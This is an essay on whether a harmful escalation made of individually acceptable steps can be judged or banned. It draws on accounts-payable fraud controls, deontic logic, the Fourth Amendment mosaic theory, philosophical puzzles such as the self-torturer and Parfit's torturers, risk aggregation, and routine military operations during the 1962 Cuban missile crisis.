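# Judging an escalation made of individually acceptable steps

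## The argument and the two questions it raises

An escalation is a chain of actions in which force, power or possible harm grows from the earlier actions to the later ones. Some harmful escalations consist entirely of actions that people take every day for ordinary reasons and that no one would object to individually. These chains are hard to write rules for, because most rules apply to one action at a time. Here, a step is one action in the chain, judged on its own, and the composite is the whole chain, judged as a unit.

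For example, a clerk in an accounts office may add a supplier to the company's books, approve an invoice, and release a payment. The company needs all of this done daily and could not ban any of it. But a clerk who holds all three permissions can invent a supplier, give it his own bank account, approve an invoice for work that nobody did, and send himself the money. The first step only puts a false name in a database, the second makes the company appear to owe money, and the third transfers that money to the clerk.

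This happened at Facebook, where a manager stole nearly $5 million through gaps in how the company created suppliers and approved invoices, according to IOFM's *Three Vendor Audits Every AP Team Should Be Running* (2026), a podcast for people who pay company bills. Many people can also have the opportunity. In June 1998, more than 1,800 US Air Force and Defense Department finance staff could enter contract details, invoices, delivery reports and payment addresses in a single payment system, which was all a person needed to create a fraudulent payment, according to GAO's *Financial Management*, a report by the agency that audits federal spending for Congress.

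The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means giving the steps to different people. In its *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), GAO asks federal managers to separate the authority to approve transactions from the custody of assets and from the accounting. All the steps still take place, but no single person can perform them all. GAO concedes that this cannot absolutely prevent abuse, since two employees can collude, and that some offices have too few people to split the work.

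The clerk's case is easy, because everyone agrees that theft is wrong and the remedy is fairly cheap. Where people disagree about the harm, or where no cheap remedy exists, someone will usually defend the chain with an argument like this:

1. Each step in the chain is acceptable on its own.
2. People take each of these steps in normal operations, for good reasons.
3. A ban on the chain must either forbid some of the steps, and so reach their normal uses, or forbid only the chain, and then somebody needs a way to recognise the chain in time.
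4. So a ban on the chain is hard to justify.

An unstated premise of the argument is that the drawbacks of both options in the third line outweigh their benefits. Whether they do varies a great deal. The clerk's employer can't use the first option, because no company can stop paying its suppliers. The second is only a nuisance, because a database can flag any payment for which the same login performed all three steps.

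People also draw two different conclusions from these premises, that the composite is acceptable and that it is burdensome to ban. The second does not imply the first. If a three-person office cannot afford to split its duties, that does not make it acceptable for the bookkeeper to fraudulently pay himself. GAO similarly treats the difficulty of one remedy as a reason to look for another, telling managers who cannot practically separate duties to design some other control.

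To reach the stronger conclusion, the argument would need a further rule, that whatever consists of acceptable steps is itself acceptable.

### Why permissions do not add up

That rule is logically false. Georg Henrik von Wright (1956), the Finnish philosopher who founded modern deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty, made this point near the start of *Deontic Logic*. In his example, a woman is free to promise a friend a book or not, and free to keep the book, but she is not free to promise it and then keep it.

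The mechanism is simple. Call promising the book A and keeping it B, and write P for "it is permissible to". On von Wright's account an act is permissible if at least one way of filling in the rest of the story is permissible:

- P(A) is true if P(A and B) is true or P(A and not B) is true.
- P(B) is true if P(A and B) is true or P(not A and B) is true.

She may promise the book, because she may promise it and then hand it over. She may also keep the book, because she may keep it having promised nothing. Neither permission depends on P(A and B), the false claim that she may both promise the book and keep it.

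The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the now standard version in terms of possible worlds. An act is permissible if it happens in at least one acceptable world, meaning one in which people meet all their obligations. Two acts can therefore each be permissible even if no acceptable world contains both. By contrast, an obligatory act happens in every acceptable world, so in the standard system a duty to do A and a duty to do B together imply a duty to do both.

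Showing that each step is permissible therefore doesn't show that the steps are permissible together. Three acts, each of which a person may do or leave undone, make eight combinations, and ten acts make 1,024. Von Wright treats the permissibility of each combination as a separate question, except that they cannot all be impermissible. He also ignores the order of the acts, which often matters in an escalation, so the actual number of open questions is larger.

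None of this shows that any particular composite is wrong. Two individually permissible acts are sometimes permissible together and sometimes not, so anyone who objects to the pair still has to say why. The reason is obvious in the case of the promise, but it isn't for many chains.

The first premise is also ambiguous, because whether each of the clerk's steps was acceptable depends on whether one means the kind of act or the particular act. Approving an invoice is acceptable, but approving one for work that the clerk knows nobody did is fraud, whatever comes before or after. Von Wright applied permission to kinds of act, such as smoking or theft, and the first premise is most plausible when read that way. The approval may look to a supervisor like every other approval that week, but the particular act can still be wrong because of what the clerk knows. Anyone who relies on the premise ought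 to say which reading they mean.

### Step rules and path rules

A step rule is one that someone can apply by looking at a single step, for example "no payment above $10,000 without a second signature." A path rule requires looking at the sequence or its running total, for example "no more than $50,000 a year to one supplier without a second signature." Step rules are easy to apply and predictable, but a clerk can avoid the second signature by splitting $54,000 into six payments of $9,000. The path rule would still require the signature, provided that someone keeps the records and can tell which payments belong together.

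A path rule can sometimes become a step rule. Suppose an office forbids anyone to approve invoices from a supplier that he added himself. This is a path rule, because someone has to look up who added the supplier. If the office instead gives each clerk only one of the three permissions in advance, the software only has to check who is asking to do what, and the history no longer matters.

American courts have argued over this choice for more than a decade. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and judges traditionally examined each police act separately to decide whether it was a search. If no single act was, there was no violation. In 2010, however, a federal appeals court held that when police tracked a car by GPS for 28 days, the tracking as a whole was a search even if no single part of it was. Kerr (2012) named this approach in *The Mosaic Theory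 of the Fourth Amendment* and argued against it, although five Supreme Court justices had by then endorsed some form of it.

Kerr's objections apply to path rules well beyond policing. He asked how long surveillance must last before it counts, whether camera footage and phone records go into the same total, and whether it matters if different officers gathered them in different investigations. He expected courts to need many years to answer, by which time the technology would be obsolete. He still thought the concern behind the theory was legitimate, and he preferred to address it by declaring that certain single steps are always searches. Kerr therefore thought a path rule's drawbacks were too great, but he did not conclude that every step on the path was acceptable.

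The Supreme Court first went the other way, counting seven days of phone-location records in aggregate in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* recounts the confusion that followed in the lower courts. In June 2026, the Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a few hours of location data from Google, and held that police conduct a search when they demand such records "even though for only a limited time", as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reports. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, thinks this may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. If so, a step rule has largely replaced a path rule. Nobody has to count days any more, but a request for a few hours of these records now counts as a search just as a request for several months does.

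### How a composite forms

The GPS case is an example of accumulation, in which similar steps add up until their total passes some limit. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, explains that tracking a car for three months might require a warrant even if tracking it for three minutes would not. A rule against accumulation needs a running total and a limit, and the limit will always look a little arbitrary because the steps just before and after it are so similar.

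In a combination, by contrast, different steps are harmless separately but harmful together, and repeating any one of them, however often, would not do the damage. The clerk's fraud works this way. So does blackmail: a person may lawfully threaten to reveal someone's secret, and may lawfully ask him for money, but commits a crime by doing both at once. Not everyone agrees that the law is right about this. *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015) treats the puzzle as one that arises only for legal theorists who don't know libertarian theory. A running total is useless for applying a rule against combination, because somebody has to know which steps are dangerous together.

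In baseline drift, people judge each step against the one before it and lose sight of the starting point. Suppose the clerk may approve any monthly invoice that is within 3 percent of the previous month's. A supplier who raises the price by 3 percent every month will double it in two years, and every invoice will pass. The check works as designed but uses the wrong baseline. The fix can be simple if someone has kept the original figure. A rule that no invoice may exceed the contract price by more than 10 percent is a step rule, because the clerk needs only the contract and the invoice to apply it.

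These mechanisms can occur together, and any of them can operate with or without a plan. The clerk who pays himself has a plan. But suppose one clerk adds the same supplier twice by mistake, a second approves both copies of its invoice because each looks correct, and a third pays whatever the second has approved. The company loses money through a series of steps that nobody intended. *Separation of Duties*, US government guidance on purchase cards, lists preventing innocent errors as a purpose of the practice, along with preventing fraud.

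Whether there is a planner affects what a rule can achieve. A planner adapts to the rule, for example by splitting a payment to stay under a limit or recruiting the colleague whose job was to check him. Without a planner, nobody is looking for a way round a new control, so even a crude one may be enough. But blame is harder to place without a planner. Von Wright's combinations are all acts of one person, and where three clerks each contribute a step, nobody has performed the combined act. We can still say that the outcome is bad, or that the office should have arranged its work differently, but those judgments are about a result or an institution, not anybody's course of conduct.

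### The two questions

The first question is whether a composite can be unacceptable when none of its steps is. This is logically possible, but logic alone can't determine when it is true. Legal theorists face a version of the problem in self-defence. Suppose someone goads an enemy into attacking so that she can kill him and plead self-defence. A court might accept that the killing was defensive and still hold her liable for the whole scheme. Or it might decide that the scheme deprives her of the defence, in which case the killing was never an innocent step. The law professor Russell Christopher, in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, challenges both solutions and asks whether the status of the part governs the whole or the whole governs the part. People who hold that only steps can fairly be ruled on have a serious point, because a person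 can check a step against a rule before taking it but may have no way of knowing what it will become part of.

The second question is which link to break, and how, if a ban on the whole chain is hard to justify. It arises even for those who are sure that the composite is unacceptable. A link is a step, or the passage from one step to the next, at which someone can stop the chain. The clerk's employer could check new suppliers, invoices, or payments, or it could instead divide the permissions among its staff. Each choice burdens different people and leaves a different way to complete the chain.

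## Thought experiments in which each step seems permissible and the result does not

It is logically possible for a series of steps to be unacceptable as a whole when each step is acceptable, but it is hard to find a real example that everyone agrees on. Someone can usually reply that one of the steps was unacceptable all along, like the invoice that the clerk knew was false. Philosophers therefore invent cases in which they can fix the size of every step.

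### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that constantly passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and the increases are so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may try all the settings and compare them. He must then return to his previous setting and either stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently move down.

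Every week he has the same good reason to move up a setting, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give all of it back to turn the device off. His preferences are circular, because he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

This resembles baseline drift, but the usual cure, comparing the present with the starting point, doesn't work. The man hasn't forgotten his starting point, because he can revisit it every week, and he has known since the first week how setting 1,000 feels. By comparing his present setting with 0, he may learn that he has gone too far, but not which setting is the last good one, because that setting feels exactly like the next.

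Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then keep to it. He could choose by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 100, 200 and 300, along with the money each brings. Suppose he settles on 200, which earns him $2 million. When he gets there, he has to refuse the offer to move to 201, even though it is as attractive as the 200 offers he has already accepted.

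That refusal is hard to explain. On the standard theory of practical rationality, a person should not pass up something that he prefers, all things considered, and can still have. The man at setting 200 prefers 201, and he can't say why he chose 200 over 201 except that he had to choose something. Quinn thinks the standard theory is wrong here, and that a sensible plan can give a person reason to turn down something he prefers. The plan also turns a path rule into a step rule, because the man only has to look at the dial and no longer has to judge his whole history with the device.

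Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, agree that the self-torturer must stop but don't think he needs a plan. They call a project vague if no definite moment completes it. Staying reasonably free of pain is a vague project, because a thousand turns of the dial ruin it even though no single turn does. Ordinary reasoning about means and ends requires the man to serve both of his aims, money and a tolerable life. He must therefore stop somewhere, but many settings are permissible stopping points, even though at each of them he would prefer one more step.

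The two answers differ on where the man goes wrong if he ends up at 1,000. On Quinn's account, the step that took him past his planned stopping point was a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman can say that he went wrong over the nineteen years without going wrong in any particular week. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum later defended the general claim that a person's rationality over a period does not depend only on his rationality at each moment within it. If he is right, a series of steps can be a mistake even when no single step is.

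Quinn thought the self-torturer's predicament was common, writing that "most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013). But few harmful escalations are as simple as his, because he harms only himself, takes every step himself, and can plan.

### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) divided the steps among many people. In what he called the bad old days, a thousand torturers each had one victim. Each torturer turned a switch a thousand times, and each turn increased the victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. By the end of the day, the victim was in severe pain. The torturers then changed their method so that each pressed a button once, which turned every victim's switch once. The victims suffered exactly as before, but no torturer made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

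Dividing the steps among several people protected the accounts office against fraud, because no one could then complete it alone. When the steps are parts of a torture, dividing them doesn't help the victims, and it gives every torturer an excuse.

Parfit rejects the excuse, claiming that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He limits the people who together do the harm to the smallest group whose members, by all acting differently, would have spared the victims. Without this limit, a passer-by could share the blame for whatever happened nearby.

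Parfit says that each press is wrong because of the set it belongs to, not that the presses are permissible and only their combination is wrong. On his view, the moral status of the whole determines that of each part, which is one of the possibilities Christopher raised about self-defence. A torturer may therefore need to know what the other 999 are doing before he can tell whether he is doing wrong.

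Parfit also considers a torturer who comes to work alone on a day when the victims are already in considerable pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, which has the same effect on them as one press in the middle of an ordinary day. But he is not part of a group that does harm, so the claim about sets can't explain why his press is wrong. Anyone who thinks it is wrong has to say, as Parfit was willing to, that a pain can get worse by less than the sufferer can notice, and that this matters.

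Other philosophers deny that a series of presses could do so much harm unless some single press made a noticeable difference. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues roughly as follows. If the victim is asked after every press how much it hurts, he answers "a little" at the start and "terribly" at the end, so his answer must change between one press and the next, and that press made a noticeable difference. No torturer knows whether his own press will be the one, so each risks causing a noticeable harm, which is enough to make pressing wrong.

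That risk is easy to underestimate. If each press accounts on average for a thousandth of a victim's suffering and affects a thousand victims, its expected harm equals the whole day's torture of one person. By this measure, each torturer does as much harm as he did in the bad old days.

Julia Nefsky (2011) replies that Kagan has not shown that there must be such a press, because an answer can change without any change in feeling. Someone who looks along a row of colour samples from red to orange has to switch words somewhere, even if he can't tell any two neighbouring samples apart.

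If Kagan is right, the harmless torturers are not an example of a bad composite made of acceptable steps, because each step carries an expected harm. Anyone who calls a step acceptable has failed to multiply the probability of harm by its size. This reply works well when similar steps add up towards a total. It works less well when the harm depends on a combination of steps, since one step may carry no expected harm unless somebody takes the others.

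The case is also easier than most real ones because nobody needs a torture button for normal operations. Banning its use would prevent nothing useful, whichever philosopher is right about why pressing it is wrong. The argument for leaving an escalation alone depends on people having good reasons to take its steps.

### A small risk taken many times

People constantly take small risks, and they have good reason to. Suppose a useful activity carries a 1 percent chance of seriously harming someone each time, and that each outcome is independent of the others. If people do it twice, the chance of no harm is 0.99 × 0.99. In general, if the risk is *p* and people take it *n* times, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

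| Times taken | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A hundred takings don't make harm certain, because some runs of a hundred include two or more harms and others include none. The chance of at least one harm is about 63 percent whenever the number of takings is large and the risk of each is one divided by that number. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case in which each of forty million Californians has a gun pointed at him with a one in forty million chance of firing. The chance that at least one of them dies is again 63 percent, and the chance that at least two die is 26 percent.

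Simply saying that each taking is still permissible can cause a lot of trouble, as Dougherty (2013) shows in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. He starts with two beliefs that most people share. One is that we may expose someone to a negligible risk of death for her own small benefit, for example by driving her to the airport to spare her the subway. The other is that we may not cure headaches, however many, if the alternative is to save someone else's life.

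Dougherty then imagines a patient who has swallowed poison. A reliable antidote will certainly save her but leave her with a headache. A risky one will almost certainly save her and cure the headache too, but it has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing. If the risk is small enough, you may give her the risky antidote. The next day another patient arrives in the same condition, and then another. Dougherty argues that if you may do this once, you may do it for any number of patients. But over a long enough series, about one patient in every billion will almost certainly die while the rest lose their headaches, which is a trade we began by agreeing nobody may make. Dougherty doesn't say which belief to give up, and he admits he has found no satisfactory way out.

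The weak point is the move from one patient to any number of them. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, argues that it is ambiguous. It may mean that, for each patient, you may give her the chancy antidote. Or it may mean that you may give it to all of them. Dougherty needs the stronger claim, which doesn't follow, since permissions don't add up. Kirkpatrick mentions a person whose shot has a one in four chance of causing serious harm. If he fires at two people, he almost doubles the chance that he hurts somebody. (The exact figure is 44 percent.)

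This blocks the proof, but it doesn't tell the doctor when to stop. The billionth patient has the same headache as the first and faces the same tiny risk, regardless of the earlier treatments. If the doctor refuses her the chancy antidote, he can't point to anything about her case that justifies it, just as the self-torturer can't point to anything about setting 200 that justifies stopping there.

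The most sensible answer is probably that each risk is permissible only within a total limit, which someone has to set. If people should accept a total risk of at most 10 percent, they may take a 1 percent risk ten times but not eleven, and the eleventh is wrong only because of the ten before it. They could instead reduce each risk to 0.1 percent, which would keep the total just under 10 percent after a hundred steps. That would give them a rule they could apply to each step separately, but only if they can guess in advance how many steps there will be.

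It also matters who bears the risks. If a hundred people each bear one, none of them faces more than a 1 percent risk. A person who bears all hundred faces a 63 percent risk over the whole course, but the risk on each occasion is still only 1 percent, because she has already survived the earlier ones. Someone who judges each risk separately will never consider the 63 percent risk.

Looking at the whole series does not always favour caution. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we see each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse of us would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time, however risky. A general ban on risks that will eventually hurt someone would also be intolerable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that it would rule out air travel, since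 parts occasionally fall off planes and injure people below.

### Frick's decomposition test

Among philosophers, contractualists come closest to saying that acceptable steps make an acceptable whole. According to T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory, an act is right if it can be justified to each person on principles that no one could reasonably reject. Only individuals' objections count, and nobody may add up many small ones to outweigh a large one. Contractualists disagree about whether people's objections to a risky act should be based on their prospects before anyone acts (the ex ante view) or on what the act can be expected to do to someone in the end (the ex post view).

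*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view. In its main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. For a single child, the risky vaccine is the better choice. Frick argues that the same is true of every other child, so the risky vaccine is justifiable to all of them, even though about a thousand will die.

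Here Frick does infer that the whole is acceptable because its parts are. But the parts are different people, each of whom has better prospects with the gamble than without it. He has a separate test for successive stages of a procedure.

He needs one because the ex ante view seems to allow too much. Suppose a society draws lots to select a few people for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether they consent or not. Before the draw, everyone may have better prospects under this rule, since they will probably benefit from the medical advances and probably won't be selected. Yet almost nobody thinks the rule is acceptable.

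Frick's solution is to break the procedure into its stages. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) states this decomposition test as the requirement that a rule for an activity with several stages can be acceptable only if the voluntary actions at every stage are justifiable to each person at that time. The draw may pass, but the experiments don't, because the experimenters would have to justify them to people who already know they have lost the draw.

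Justifiability at every stage is therefore a necessary condition for the whole, but not a sufficient one. Because the condition is stated with "only if", we can condemn a procedure for one bad stage, but we can't approve it just because all its stages are good. Frick also has a reason not to claim sufficiency. According to Suikkanen, he takes certain cases of social risk to show that justifiability to each person is only one of the things that make actions right. On that view, a procedure could be justifiable to every individual at every stage and still be wrong for some other reason, such as the number of people it will kill.

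Someone who defends an escalation by pointing to its acceptable steps needs the sufficient condition, so he gets no help from the test.

One problem with the test is that it conflicts with the principle behind Frick's vaccine argument. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, identifies this as the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any alternative. The medical lottery may meet that condition before the draw, so Frick must limit the principle whenever a later stage would fail the test. He can reply that the experimenters owe a justification to the person they are about to experiment on, however good the lottery looked to that person before the draw, but then better prospects for everyone are no longer enough to justify an option.

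Another problem is that a procedure can be judged permissible because nobody knows who will suffer. Frick measures risk by what people know. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected loss is 0.38 points if he shoots at the ordinary box and 0.48 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

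Steuwer uses a wartime story, which may not be true, to examine procedures with several stages. Pilots at an air base had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would be safe. Drawing lots raises every pilot's chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, but sending the losers to certain death fails the decomposition test. Steuwer then supposes that all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes carry the heavy loads. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot now faces a 50 percent risk of death. The order to fly may pass the test if risk is measured Frick's way, but Steuwer finds the plan just as objectionable. He would count the real chances, whether or not people know them, while Rüger doubts that such chances exist. Until this disagreement is settled, an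 organiser can get a procedure past the test by deliberately not finding out whom it will hurt.

Endörfer objects that the ex ante view also gives the wrong answer about what we owe people injured by a permissible risk. He describes an Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. The lifetime risk to each person under the flight paths was one in a million. If Jeb's objection to the flights is only as strong as that risk, so is his claim to compensation, and an injury worth $1 million would entitle him to $1, which Endörfer calls callous.

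Steuwer nevertheless offers a good argument for those who want to judge only the parts. Suppose polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical that would prevent this has a one in forty million chance of killing each person. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, the chance that at least one person dies is just over 1 percent, and someone who takes the ex post view might accept it. Across the state it is 63 percent, and the same person might refuse. That person would then let every county release the chemical but not the state, although each resident would face the same risk either way. Steuwer finds this absurd. If no county wrongs anybody, it is hard to see whom the state would wrong.

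There may be no individual whom the state wrongs. But this would show that the state does nothing wrong only if every wrong must be a wrong to some individual, and a state official has an obvious reason to care how many people are likely to die. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people, even when doing so is certain to harm a few. If so, someone should consider the total risk, which a county government is badly placed to do.

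### The slippery slope as the reverse inference

A slippery slope argument condemns the first step because the end is unacceptable. This is logically no better than approving the end because each step is acceptable. The self-torturer's setting 1,000 is terrible, but it doesn't follow that anything is wrong with setting 1, where he has $10,000 and feels nothing.

In *Which Slopes Are Slippery?*, Bernard Williams (1985) separates the claim that the slope leads to something horrible from the claim that any place to stop would be arbitrary. The second claim is often true but rarely decisive. A speed limit could as reasonably be a few miles an hour higher or lower, and drivers can still obey it. The important question is whether people will in fact keep to a limit once they have set it.

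The argument therefore needs a mechanism by which the first step makes the later ones more likely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh catalogued several in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). An early step can make a later one cheaper. Once a city has paid for street cameras, for example, it costs little to start keeping the recordings. An early step can also change attitudes, because many people take what the law permits as a guide to what is right. Or people may ignore small changes, so each step passes because it differs little from the one before. This last mechanism is baseline drift, used here to predict that later steps will follow.

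Even when a mechanism connects the steps, a long slippery slope is less likely to reach its end than it seems. If the harm comes five decisions after the first step, and each decision has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the harm is 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 3 percent. The person making the argument also has to subtract the chance that the harm would have happened without the first step.

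He must then explain why people should stop at the beginning rather than later. In the self-torturer's case, the mechanism of escalation is clear, because the same temptation returns every week and he can never turn the dial back. Quinn still doesn't advise him to refuse the first $10,000, because a planned stopping point lets him keep much of the money and avoid the pain. A ban on the first step makes sense when no later stopping point would hold, perhaps because other people will be making the decisions by then, or because the early steps will have weakened whoever was supposed to stop the escalation. A self-torturer who knows he always breaks his resolutions should leave the dial at 0.

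## Routine military operations in nuclear crises, from 1962 to the present

A military operation that was harmless last week can be dangerous in a crisis, because an enemy is watching and may misread it, whereas a step in the philosophers' cases has much the same effect whenever someone takes it. The best-documented examples come from October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and the two countries came close to war. Many routine military operations continued throughout. The political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered several of them for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and archives in both countries have since added detail.

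### October 1962

The United States tests its intercontinental missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which launched about 120 missiles a year in the early 1960s, according to Bowlus's *How Vandenberg Became a 'One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists'*. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force had scheduled a test of an Atlas missile for late October 1962. When the crisis began, Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, took over Vandenberg's launch sites and put nuclear warheads on nine missiles, but left the test missile unarmed. At four in the morning on 26 October, the base launched the test missile over the Pacific as planned. According to Sagan, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), political leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know about it.

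The launch was routine, since the Air Force had approved it in advance and had done the same thing many times, but the nine armed missiles nearby made it dangerous. Anyone who knew about those and then learned that a missile had left Vandenberg would have had trouble telling a test from the start of an attack. Arming missiles in a crisis is a normal precaution, and testing an unarmed one is normal maintenance, but doing both at the same base in the same week could have looked like war. Sagan could not establish whether Soviet intelligence noticed. The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962, so it may well have missed the launch.

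Sagan told Bowlus, "This was mindlessness," though some people suspect a deliberate provocation. He found that nobody investigated and that nothing changed afterwards. The problem is easy to fix because a test can usually wait, and officials did postpone tests from Vandenberg in 2013 and 2022 during periods of tension with North Korea and Russia. "Do not test missiles during a crisis" is nearly a step rule, since a base commander can follow it as long as someone tells him that there is a crisis.

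The next day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, was on a routine flight to the North Pole to collect air samples for monitoring Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he turned the wrong way. The National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has pieced together most of the timeline. HistoryNet reports that the plane's engine was shut down.

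| Washington time, 27 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Maultsby takes off from Alaska |
| 11:56 a.m. | Soviet fighters take off to intercept him |
| About noon | He enters Soviet airspace |
| 12:29 p.m. | Fighters from a second Soviet base try to intercept him |
| 1:28 p.m. | He shuts down his engine to save his last fuel, and glides |
| 1:41 p.m. | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learns that the plane is missing |
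| 1:45 p.m. | McNamara tells President Kennedy |
| 2:25 p.m. | Maultsby lands in Alaska |

The Air Force sent two F-102 fighters to guide Maultsby home and keep the Soviet fighters out of American airspace, which was the normal job of fighters in Alaska. But ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* explains that the US military had raised its alert level earlier that week to DEFCON 3, two levels above normal peacetime readiness, and that the squadron had then replaced its conventional weapons with nuclear-tipped missiles. An ordinary rescue therefore sent nuclear weapons towards Soviet fighters that were trying to shoot down an American plane. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step."

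Unlike the missile test, this sequence included an obvious error, because nobody meant Maultsby to fly over Siberia. The other steps went as intended. McNamara removed the first step by cancelling all the air-sampling flights, and he recalled a second U-2 already on its way to the Pole.

The US Navy was hunting Soviet submarines near the blockade line. Its destroyers signalled to submerged submarines with practice depth charges, which are loud but do little damage. Kennedy and his advisers discussed this procedure, and on 24 October the Navy published a notice that submarines should surface heading east when they heard four or five harmless explosions. The State Department sent the notice to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but Soviet submarine commanders have said that it never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The US Navy didn't know that each of the four submarines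 carried a nuclear torpedo, or that their captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack breached the hull.

On 27 October, one of these submarines, B-59, ran down its batteries while destroyers pursued it, and had to surface. The worst moment came after that, according to Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard, whose account the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells around it. Arkhipov said only that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, might have dived and believed himself at war. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, later said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer was blocking the stairs, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order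 never reached the torpedo crew. In the popular version, three officers instead voted underwater on whether to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov refused.

Ketov wasn't on board, and Arkhipov was plainly unhappy that anyone was discussing the incident, so neither account settles the matter. Not all the American steps were routine. A former officer recalled, in a report carried by the National Security Archive, that the crew of one destroyer, the USS Beale, resented being limited to practice charges and added hand grenades packed in toilet roll tubes. Judging each step on its own makes sense for the grenades and the gunfire, because an admiral could have forbidden them without knowing about the rest of the chain. The signalling charges are harder to judge that way, because their safety depended on a message that the Navy had good reason to think it had delivered.

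All three of these incidents differ from a plain malfunction, such as one that happened the same week. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the signal for a Soviet attack instead, and the pilots started their engines. A commander checked with Duluth, then drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. Sagan recounts the incident in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. No one would defend a wrongly wired alarm as an acceptable step, and an electrician can fix it without restricting anything useful, so the argument that a chain of steps is hard to ban because people need the steps doesn't apply.

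### How a conventional war can threaten nuclear forces

The political scientist Barry Posen identified a form of escalation that requires neither a malfunction nor an unlucky coincidence. In Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, it follows from fighting an ordinary war competently. The mechanism works roughly like this:

1. Two nuclear-armed states fight each other with conventional weapons.
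2. One attacks the other's radars, air defences, submarines and command posts, because this is how it expects to win.
3. Some of these targets also protect the other side's nuclear forces, warn of attacks on them, or carry orders to them.
4. The other side sees its nuclear forces becoming more vulnerable and can't tell whether that is the purpose.
5. It disperses its nuclear weapons, gives junior commanders more authority over them, or uses some before it loses them.

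Posen's early example, in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), was NATO's northern flank. In a war, Western navies would have wanted to sink Soviet attack submarines before they could reach the Atlantic. But the Soviet Union kept many of its missile-carrying submarines in the same northern waters. A NATO captain who sank one of these by mistake while doing his ordinary job would have destroyed part of the Soviet nuclear deterrent.

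These steps accumulate as well as combine. Losing one missile submarine would hardly have left the Soviet Union defenceless, but at some point the losses would have become intolerable, and NATO could not have known where that point was. It also could not easily have ordered its navies to leave all submarines alone. Posen wanted leaders to recognise these pressures beforehand and guard against them.

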